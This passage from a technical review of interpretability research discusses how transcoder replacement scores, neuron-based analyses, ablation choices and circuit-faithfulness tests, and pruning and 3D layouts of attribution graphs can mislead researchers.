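Both scores measure how much of a graph consists of features, and neither involves an experiment on the original model. A graph made entirely of features could still have the wrong edges. A shortcut like the one for Copenhagen can even improve the replacement score, because a shorter path passes through fewer error nodes.

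In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and the separate transcoders 0.37, though their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length alone could produce a gap that large in the replacement scores. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average paths had 2.3 and 3.7 steps, and raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.60 and 0.40. This calculation is rough because it borrows path lengths from another prompt, but it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scored higher more because its paths had fewer steps than because the steps were better.

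### Why 98.7 percent and 50 percent don't compare

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported much higher agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of chatbots that store facts about a user and look them up in later conversations. They used a separate transcoder for each layer of several Qwen3 models. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7 percent of the time.

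The figures of 50 percent and almost 99 percent come from different tests, so they don't show that replacement models have improved by that much. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three tasks: extracting a fact, deciding what to do with it, and answering from stored facts. Every prompt ended partway through a structured reply. In the second task, the only sensible next words were ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and removed the easy tokens.

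The choice of prompts alone can produce most of such a difference. Suppose a replacement model matches the original on 99 percent of easy tokens and 50 percent of hard ones. It would score 50 percent on a test with only hard tokens and 94 percent on a test where nine in ten tokens are easy.

Mao and colleagues trace their circuits in a local replacement model that includes error terms, and they don't say whether they removed these terms for the test that gave 98.7 percent agreement. If they left them in, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed. The average KL divergence between the predicted probabilities was 0.0004, which would be remarkably small for a model with imitations in place of all 28 MLPs and looks more like rounding error.

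This question affects one of the paper's main findings. Suppressing the ten most important features for deciding what to do with a fact clearly changed the smallest model's behaviour, but suppressing those for extracting facts or answering had almost no effect. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models develop the mechanism for deciding first, and they cite the 98.7 percent figure to rule out poor transcoders as the explanation. But if error terms carried the extracted facts, the outputs would match just as well and suppressing the extraction features would still have almost no effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the field's risks, and Mao and colleagues' conclusion may be an example.

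The Qwen3-8B scores in *Cross-Layer TopK* come from prompts closer to Ameisen and colleagues' set. They exclude common words, words that already appeared in the prompt, and any word the model predicted with more than about 82 percent confidence. Even so, the average replacement score of 0.617 on these prompts shouldn't be compared with the 0.61 from "Examiner interviews are available via", because that is the score of one graph for a different model.

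Scores on ordinary text are also weak evidence of how well the replacement model matches the original on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. People trying to get around a model's safety training often write strange prompts on purpose, so the graphs may fail on the prompts that safety researchers care about.

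### The case for using the model's own neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata (October 2026), argues that people can mostly read the original network's neurons, so researchers can study it directly without first training a replacement model to untangle it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was one of the researchers who first described neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. He now thinks he and others misread the evidence.

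His explanation is that neurons grow by generalising, as a tree branch grows smaller branches. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. He kept the size and training data the same but used later improvements to the design, and found 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. At least for that model, this challenges the idea that networks mix concepts because they have too few neurons.

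For language models, he reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, since they can do different things. Roughly 90 percent of these sides had one main function, another 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

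The 90 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as one function. When a neuron for the Titanic is only weakly active, the text may be about sea voyages in general or about steam engines. People could disagree about whether that neuron has one function or three. Cammarata says the figure changes with such decisions and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

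The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. The description "ships" would probably pick out a Titanic neuron's texts almost as well as "the Titanic". A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the model repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This is better evidence because it tests the description by its effect on the original model. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have unrelated functions.

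inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first experiment on 23 open models and asked what share of its neurons each one needed to keep the loss within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, still far above the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues had kept. The number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. So larger models are sparser in relative terms, but somebody who wants to draw them faces many more active neurons.

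Other researchers have objected that Cammarata's claim goes too far. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper that introduced transcoders for tracing circuits, says it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). A neuron such as the Titanic neuron is readable enough to label a node if we know its general theme, but predicting what it does on a particular prompt takes a much more exact description.

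*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two further criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's audit, because someone could label every neuron and still not know how the neurons work together.

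In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary text might not fit it in those situations, just as the transcoder failed on the scrambled request for malware.

Some support for neurons comes from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where researchers also built the best-known replacement models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Single neurons are therefore useful, but one that detects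 harmful text well may not be a good node in a causal graph.

Neurons have a clear advantage as the nodes of a graph, whether or not 90 percent of them have a single function, because they are parts of the original model. The graph therefore needs no error nodes for the MLPs, and it can't contain a feature that the model lacks or skip a layer because a shortcut was easier to train. The edges between neurons still need a rule such as RelP, and the labels can still be wrong.

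A graph built from neurons is bigger. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer on each token, whereas the transcoder for Qwen3-8B used an average of 10 features per layer. The models differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a picture with about 30 times as many nodes would be very hard to read. If its maker drops most of the neurons to make it readable, the picture again shows a simplified model, and researchers can only tell whether the simplification changed the mechanism by intervening on the full model.

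## Whether interventions can single out one true graph

Intervening on the full model seems like the fairest way to judge a graph, because the result doesn't depend on how the edges were calculated or the labels chosen. A researcher ablates everything outside the circuit the graph shows, then runs the model. If the model behaves as before, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour; otherwise, it is missing something important.

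This is the best argument for trusting interventions over any score. But researchers can ablate a part in several ways, which often give different results, and more than one circuit can pass the same test.

### Three things to ask of a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the task in which GPT-2 Small has to name Mary, and not John, as the person who received the drink. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into 7 classes by function. They judged it by three criteria:

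- Faithfulness: the behaviour stays the same when everything outside the circuit is gone.
- Completeness: the circuit leaves out nothing that matters. If a researcher removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still behave alike, whichever parts those are.
- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every part, there should be some situation, perhaps with other parts already removed, in which it makes a difference.

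Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than usual. A faithful circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, but it could do so by a different route. Completeness partly guards against this, but nobody can test every combination of parts. Many later researchers use a simpler version of completeness, in which they remove the whole circuit and check that the behaviour collapses.

For the Mary-and-John task, the faithfulness score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name:

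- score = (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John" in the circuit) / (the same difference in the full model) × 100

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87 percent.

### What to put in place of a missing part

Later layers always need an input, so a researcher who removes a part has to replace its output with something. Suppose a head writes 4 when the answer is "Mary" and 2 when it is "John". The average of 3 tells later layers that a name comes next, and the difference from the average tells them which name. On a prompt whose answer is "Mary", the common methods give these values:

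| Type of ablation | Replacement | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 0 |
| Mean | The average over many prompts | 3 |
| Resample | The value from another prompt, as in patching | 2 or 4 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average | Found by training |

Zero ablation removes both pieces of information. Mean ablation removes only the choice of name, while resampling can supply the wrong name. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument for resampling based on the concern that zeros and averages take a model too far from values that could occur. In the example, the head never writes 0 or 3.

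*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablating part of a model. Deletion is the loss of what the part contributed. Spoofing is harm from the replacement, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation replaces the part's output with a constant and reduces spoofing as much as any constant can.

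For the typical head or MLP in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. The constant it substitutes contains no information about the particular prompt, so the extra damage from the other methods must be spoofing. The choice of replacement can therefore make a part look several times as important as it is.

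The choice of ablation method also affects how good a published circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit Li and Janson found with as many edges as the hand-made Mary-and-John circuit had 29 percent less error. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84 to 85 percent less error than the hand-made one. But optimal ablation can hide a part of the mechanism that zero ablation would expose, because its trained constant can supply anything that is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that a name comes next.

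Recent tests show the same sensitivity. In *CircuitKIT*, a circuit for this task in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.00 under patching, but only 0.35 when everything outside it was set to zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely" about the same neurons.

### How far the score of one circuit moved

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified in ablation experiments. A researcher also decides:

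- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole parts or single edges
- whether to do so at every token position or only at some
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

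Miller and colleagues then retested the Mary-and-John circuit. Its 87 percent score came from mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. When they ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100 percent, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The difference matters because the published circuit is a set of edges, and ablating only the heads outside it leaves every connection between the heads inside it, including connections that the graph doesn't show. Scores were also lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when every token position was ablated rather than specific ones.

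Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 2 on both:

- ratio of the averages: 2 / 2.5 = 80 percent
- average of the ratios: (50 + 200) / 2 = 125 percent

Wang and colleagues used the first calculation. The second gave substantially higher scores for their circuit. It also shows how much the circuit's performance varied between prompts, with some scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A score can be this high simply because the model's own preference is small. If the model prefers the right name by only 0.01 and the circuit by 2, the score is 20,000 percent. But a good average that hides many large errors is a poor basis for a picture of a single prompt.

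Miller and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the best circuit for a set of prompts is "undefined" without specifying the ablation and the measure of success. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known because it was compiled from instructions. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge supplies only each token's position, which is the same for every input. The edge seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

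Three automatic search methods had appeared to do badly on this model, but they were scored against a circuit derived using zero ablation, while the methods used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to derive the reference circuit too and made all three methods work on edges, each one recovered the circuit perfectly.

The example supports a slightly weaker claim than "undefined" suggests. Everyone can agree that the edge exists and on what it carries, but still disagree about whether working out a token's position is part of the task. A researcher has to decide that before drawing the graph, and an experiment can't settle it.

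### Two inputs that do the same job

Redundancy is a harder problem, because even a fully specified ablation can mislead. Take an output y = min(1, a + b), with a and b both equal to 1:

- nothing removed: y = min(1, 1 + 1) = 1
- a removed: y = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1
- b removed: y = min(1, 1 + 0) = 1
- both removed: y = min(1, 0 + 0) = 0

Someone who tests one line at a time would conclude that neither matters and delete both. EAP would also miss both lines because the slope at this point is zero, but EAP-IG would detect them.

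The faithfulness test doesn't single out one circuit either. A circuit with only a is perfectly faithful, since y stays at 1 without b. A circuit with only b is just as faithful, and the two have nothing in common. Completeness rules out both and leaves only the circuit with both inputs, because in the full model b keeps y at 1 when a is removed, and a keeps it at 1 when b is removed.

Whether that circuit is also minimal depends on the definition. It is minimal by Wang and colleagues' criterion, because the output depends entirely on a once b is removed. Under a simpler criterion, a part is superfluous if removing it alone changes nothing, so both inputs are superfluous. A picture trimmed by this simpler criterion will tend to lose its backups.

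Real models may contain many such backups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, for data with a hierarchical structure, training tends to spread predictive power over several components, so that others can compensate when one is removed. However, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the first circuit from the graph, searched for a second, and found almost nothing in all four models it tested. That search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many edges, but the result is decent evidence against a compact spare circuit for that task.

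### Telling AND, OR and ADDER gates apart

Testing every combination of edges would reveal all redundancy, but 20 edges have more than a million combinations. A method that requires fewer tests uses two opposite experiments. Noising corrupts one input in a normal run, and denoising restores one input in a corrupted run.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains what each experiment misses. If a later part needs both of its inputs (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either input is enough (an OR gate), the reverse is true. In 2025, Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, added the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately. For two inputs that are 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run, the output changes like this:

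| Gate | Output | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | min(a, b) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | min(1, a + b) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | a + b | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

An edge that matters only under noising therefore belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER gate.

This also explains why some automatic searches return a different circuit each time. If a search uses noising, deletes edges as it goes and starts with *a*, it removes *a* as unnecessary and then keeps *b*, which has become essential. If it starts with *b*, it keeps *a* instead.

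Chen and colleagues combined the two experiments in GPT-2 Small. Removing one edge of a supposed OR gate had little effect on the model's predictions. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much harm as removing two, while for ADDER gates, removing the second edge added a lot of harm. These results partly follow from the method, because the researchers had sorted the edges using similar interventions. In a more independent check, removing a circuit found by both experiments damaged the model's performance more than removing a circuit of equal size found by noising alone, so the combined method had missed fewer backups.

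The circuits also became more stable. With a search method that learns which edges to keep, pairs of 1,000-edge circuits for the Mary-and-John task differed in about 90 fewer edges when Chen and colleagues used both experiments. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions. A picture could draw the inputs of an OR gate as alternatives, so that viewers don't expect the answer to change when they cut one.

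The labels depend on thresholds, though. If the noising list is much longer than the denoising list, some ADDER edges will appear only in the longer list and be mislabeled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues kept the lists about equally long to limit this, but a model may not have equal numbers of AND and OR edges. The method can also mislabel other kinds of gate. For example, an XOR gate, which is on when exactly one input is on, changes under both noising and denoising, so the method would label it an ADDER.

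### Which published circuits pass

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allowed anything from 40 to 60 percent.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
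- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers with known mechanisms. Among the others, the induction circuit repeats what followed an earlier phrase, and the docstring circuit predicts a variable name in a Python function's description. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

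| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the last two circuits come from GPT-2 Small. The induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller transformers, so no circuit from a full language model passed any of the three tests.

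These results are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem, because the tests are strict in odd ways. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better or worse than the full model, but not by how much. A circuit that always did slightly worse would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. The minimality test uses the simpler criterion, so it penalises a circuit for including backups. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges from the Mary-and-John circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Some of those edges may be useless, and others may be inputs to OR gates.

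In a less strict test, the two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 percent as large as the whole model. This is good evidence that the two circuits capture something real about the model.

Shi and colleagues also found that, when they used patching on the two GPT-2 tasks, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out the circuit alone. This strange result is a reason to be careful with knockouts. One possible explanation is that patching everything reproduces the corrupted run, which doesn't strongly favor a wrong answer, while patching only the circuit leaves a mixture of clean and corrupted activations that can push the output towards one. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

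### Six subcomponents or 150

A standard faithfulness test switches off everything outside the circuit at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this test is too easy to pass. Suppose two parts outside the circuit affect the logit of a wrong answer, one by +3 and the other by −3. Switching off both leaves the logit unchanged, so the circuit looks faithful. Switching off only the second raises the logit by 3. If the parts didn't matter, switching off any combination of them would leave the output unchanged.

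The researchers studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method splits the model's weight matrices into roughly 10,000 active subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the model's activations and writes another. The subcomponents and a remainder term add up to the original weights, so the method needs no replacement model. Training searches for a split in which any one token needs few subcomponents and the others can be turned down in any combination. An adversarial search for the most harmful combination tests this during training.

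On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest graph that would keep this prediction, first without the adversary and then with it. They tested each graph in three ways:

| Graph | Everything else removed | Everything else turned down at random | Everything else turned down by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
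| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The graph of six subcomponents is easy to read. One path carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb and signals that a pronoun may follow. Both paths are real, and when the researchers removed the last subcomponent of the first path from the full model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The same six subcomponents also work for "The lady lost her crown".

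But the six subcomponents aren't the whole explanation, as the rise from 0.586 to 0.895 suggests. A graph that does better than the model is missing whatever made the model less certain. These subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the paths that lead to other words.

Another prompt gives more direct evidence that the adversary is useful. In "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Removing a set of attention subcomponents in layer 1 from the full model lowers this to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues also removed that layer's attention subcomponents from their graph of 158 subcomponents. Under the usual test, which switches off everything outside the graph, the probability stayed at about 1.000, making an essential step look irrelevant. When the adversary controlled everything outside the graph instead, the probability fell to 0.021, close to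 the full model's result.

The required size of the graph depends on the strength of the adversary. The tests on "princess" used four search steps. For the decomposition as a whole, the gap between the original and ablated predictions (measured by KL divergence) was 0.83 after about 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. A strong enough adversary can combine many tiny, accidental effects that nobody would call part of the mechanism, and Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no satisfying rule for where to stop. The graph of 150 isn't definitive either, since the adversary still lowered "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

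### When several graphs fit all the evidence

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested neural networks small enough to search thoroughly and found that their explanations were not identifiable. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations of what its parts computed. Different algorithms also matched the network's internal values perfectly under intervention.

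Even in ideal conditions, with complete access to tiny networks, the researchers couldn't narrow the explanations down to one. This is a serious objection to the idea of one true graph, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in language models, where nobody can list every circuit.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts a model as having strongly non-unique circuits if two circuits are both faithful within a set tolerance but share few edges. For example, two circuits of 100 edges with 20 in common share 20 of their 180 distinct edges, an overlap of 11 percent. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits in real models were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. A picture of a high-confidence answer may therefore have fewer alternatives than the toy networks suggest.

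Testing circuits against more criteria helps, but only up to a point. In a toy experiment in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, many circuits tied on tests of whether each was sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Also testing whether the rest of the network could produce the behaviour by itself left one clear winning set of nodes. But several ways of drawing the edges between those nodes still had identical scores, which is a problem for a picture that consists mostly of edges.

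### Naming the interventions in advance

One reply to these objections is to ask a narrower question. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August by the company Guide Labs, define faithfulness only relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. A set of scores is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: for every intervention in the family, the change that the scores predict differs from the observed change by no more than the tolerance.
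- Validity: training has prepared the model for the states that these interventions produce.

We can judge whether a picture is correct by checking whether it agrees with the results of a chosen family of interventions. In the two-token head, the score of 0.09 for A exactly matches the effect of ablating A's content while keeping the attention weights fixed. The score is badly wrong if the family also includes masking A, which raised the logit by 3.51. For y = min(1, a + b), scores of zero for both inputs match the effect of removing either input alone, but not the effect of removing both. A picture that covers double removals must show the OR gate.

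Two different graphs can still match the results of every intervention in the family. A viewer can then use either one to predict the experiments that the maker promised to cover. Anyone who cares about the difference between them can widen the family. For example, the stand-in that computed c directly from x matched the original until the family included changes to b.

Validity is harder to satisfy. It rules out zero ablation in an ordinary model, because the zeros may put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Taken literally, it also rules out most patching. GPT-2, for example, was never trained with one head's output taken from a different prompt, even though each number is realistic by itself. By this standard, few circuit experiments on existing models would be valid.

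Madsen and colleagues accept that consequence and argue that developers should build models for which the conditions hold. Their own 8-billion-parameter model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so masking a word at test time gives it a kind of input it was trained on. Guide Labs therefore has an interest in a definition that favours its product, but the reasoning is sound for masked words. It is less convincing as a general rule, since people also want to know what a model will do in states its training didn't cover.

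For existing models, agreement is the more useful half. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly propose requiring robustness only to ablations that somebody might realistically perform. The graph of 150 subcomponents passes the adversary's test with a tolerance of 0.15 in the probability of "her", because 0.443 is within 0.15 of 0.586, but it fails with a tolerance of 0.1. The graph of six misses by 0.309 even when everything else is switched off, because it makes the probability of "her" too high.

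## What pruning, grouping and the third dimension do to a graph

A graph can match the results of every intervention its maker claims it covers, and a drawing of it can still mislead people. To fit a full attribution graph on a screen, the maker has to drop most of the edges, merge many of the remaining nodes and choose where to place each one.

### Pruning by influence

To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues use the same influence score that they compared with the effects of ablations, which ignores signs and adds up all the paths between two nodes. In symbols:

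- A(t, s) = size of the edge from s to t / total size of all the edges into t
- B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A² contains the paths with two edges, A³ the paths with three, and so on. I is the identity matrix, and the expression on the right gives the whole sum in one calculation. A node's influence is its entry in B for the answer's logit. The researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80 percent of the total. They then prune the edges between these nodes in a similar way, keeping about 98 percent of the remaining influence. They call the thresholds arbitrary.

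Ignoring signs can remove a node that matters. Suppose the word "bank" excites two features, one that adds 3 to the answer's logit and one that subtracts 3, while "river" excites a single feature that adds 1. The influence scores are:

- "bank": 3/7 + 3/7 ≈ 0.86
- "river": 1/7 ≈ 0.14

"Bank" scores six times as high as "river", but removing "bank" would leave the logit at 1, while removing "river" would lower it to 0. With a threshold of 90 percent, the rule keeps both features for "bank" and drops the one for "river", even though only "river" affects the logit.

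Ignoring signs makes sense, though, because otherwise the two paths from "bank" would cancel, and pruning might remove two features that each change the logit by 3 when ablated alone. A drawing can still show signs by colouring the lines, but the signs don't affect which lines are included.

Ameisen and colleagues show how much pruning costs for one prompt, an acronym for the made-up "International Advanced Security Group". The completeness score here treats pruned nodes as errors:

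| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first nodes pruned reduce completeness less than later ones. Going from 236 nodes to 137 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 removes only 28 and reduces it by 0.12. A picture with 27 nodes is much easier to read, but on average about 40 percent of the input to its nodes is either missing from the picture or unexplained.

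With the default settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. If the edges were spread evenly, keeping a tenth of the nodes would by itself leave about a hundredth of the edges, so pruning also removes roughly four in five of the edges between the remaining nodes. Two nodes with no edge between them in a pruned graph may therefore still be connected in the full graph, but any such connection had little influence on this answer.

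Tan and colleagues have the opposite problem with signs, because each of their nodes adds up the relevance of a whole hidden state. A hidden state that contains +5 for the answer and −5 against it gets a score of 0, so their pruning, which removes scores below a fixed threshold, could drop it from the graph. They suggest looking inside the important nodes afterwards, but that wouldn't recover a pruned node.

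The diagrams most people see are even simpler. Ameisen and colleagues pick out the parts of a pruned graph they consider most noteworthy and redraw them as a few labelled boxes. They deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out "boring" parts that the model needs, such as features for recognising a maths problem. That is reasonable in an article that also links to the full graph, but someone who sees only the diagram can't tell how much is missing.

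### Boxes that stand for many features

Each box in such a diagram is a supernode, like the one that combined three features for "Digital". Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand, using criteria that depend on the point they want to make. The features in a group may respond to similar text, promote similar words or have similar connections. The researchers tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

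They say that grouping features by hand takes a lot of work and "likely loses information". For example, a group's label describes only what its features have in common on the prompt being studied. In a graph of how the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one box for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

The same label can also stand for different features on different prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" could therefore appear in all twelve pictures without standing for the same feature in each, and a viewer comparing them would probably assume that the model had used the same part each time.

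The lines between boxes are averages. Suppose a box contains two features, one that gets 80 percent of its input from an earlier box and one that gets none. If both count equally, the line has a strength of 0.4, the same as if each feature had received 40 percent. Suppressing the earlier box would have very different effects in the two cases.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) replaced the manual step with fixed rules. They took the graph for the Dallas question in Gemma 2 and ran its features on a few related prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a "Texas" group. Another feature peaked on "is" in the original prompt, from which they could infer little. On the other prompts it peaked on "is", "the" or "as", usually just before "capital", so the rules labelled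 it "Say (capital)".

The rules put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83. A graph that people grouped by hand had 21 features in five groups and a completeness of 0.70. The automatic version has only three more groups and covers more of the computation, but each group contains 57 features on average.

To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo asked the model for the capital of another state, suppressed the features for that state and amplified the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic groups, 38 with the hand-made groups and none with random features. Amplifying the most influential features changed the answer to Austin for at most 6 states, even when those features had more total influence than the automatic groups. Many influential features probably help with any question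 about capitals, so the influence score used for pruning is a poor guide to which features are specific to Texas.

These results are good evidence that the labels fit, but weaker evidence for the lines between the boxes. The researchers could amplify the Austin features directly, so the answer might change even if the line from "Texas" to "Austin" were wrong. They also searched for the best combination of groups and the best strength for each pair of states, although they did a similar search for the random features. In a task about who painted famous pictures, the method changed the answer as intended in only 19 percent of cases.

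### What position, thickness and motion suggest

In a grid with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top, a node's position shows which token it belongs to and how early it acts. But height can mislead for a feature from a cross-layer transcoder, because it can show only the layer the feature reads from, not the layers it writes to.

Many 3D graphs use a force-based layout instead. A program treats the nodes as objects that repel one another and the edges as springs that pull connected nodes together, then moves the nodes until they settle. *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (Joos, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 138 papers on showing networks in virtual reality, in augmented reality or on very large displays. Of the 87 applications it examined, 40 used a force-based layout, more than any other kind.

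A force-directed layout often separates clusters well, but its axes have no meaning. A node from the first layer can end up beside the answer, and the same graph can take a different shape if its nodes start in different positions. A node in the middle may look central to the computation when it is there only because the layout's simulated spring forces balanced at that point.

Perspective also changes how thick lines look. If the lines are drawn as solid tubes, a tube twice as far from the viewer looks half as thick. A distant connection of strength 0.4 can then look as thick as a near one of strength 0.2, and their apparent thicknesses change as the graph rotates. Colour is safer for showing strength in 3D, as long as the program doesn't darken distant objects.

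Animation is useful for showing direction. Joos and colleagues describe an augmented reality experiment in which moving or tapered lines showed the direction of an edge better than symbols placed along it. But pulses that travel through a graph also suggest a sequence in time. A transformer does compute its layers in order, so a pulse that moves up through the layers shows a real sequence. When the model reads a prompt, though, each layer processes all the tokens together, so a pulse that moves along the sentence word by word shows an order that doesn't exist. An edge in an attribution graph also has no speed, because it is a single number for the whole forward pass.

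### Tracing a path in two and three dimensions

To use an attribution graph, a viewer must follow lines from the words to the answer. Researchers have tested this skill, called path tracing, since the 1990s, usually by highlighting two nodes and asking how they are connected. In *Path Tracing in 2D, 3D, and Physicalized Networks* (2022), McGuffin, Servera and Forest list the usual objections to 3D, which include hidden nodes, ambiguous depth and text that is hard to read. But path tracing is one of the few tasks with abstract data for which 3D has often done better than 2D.

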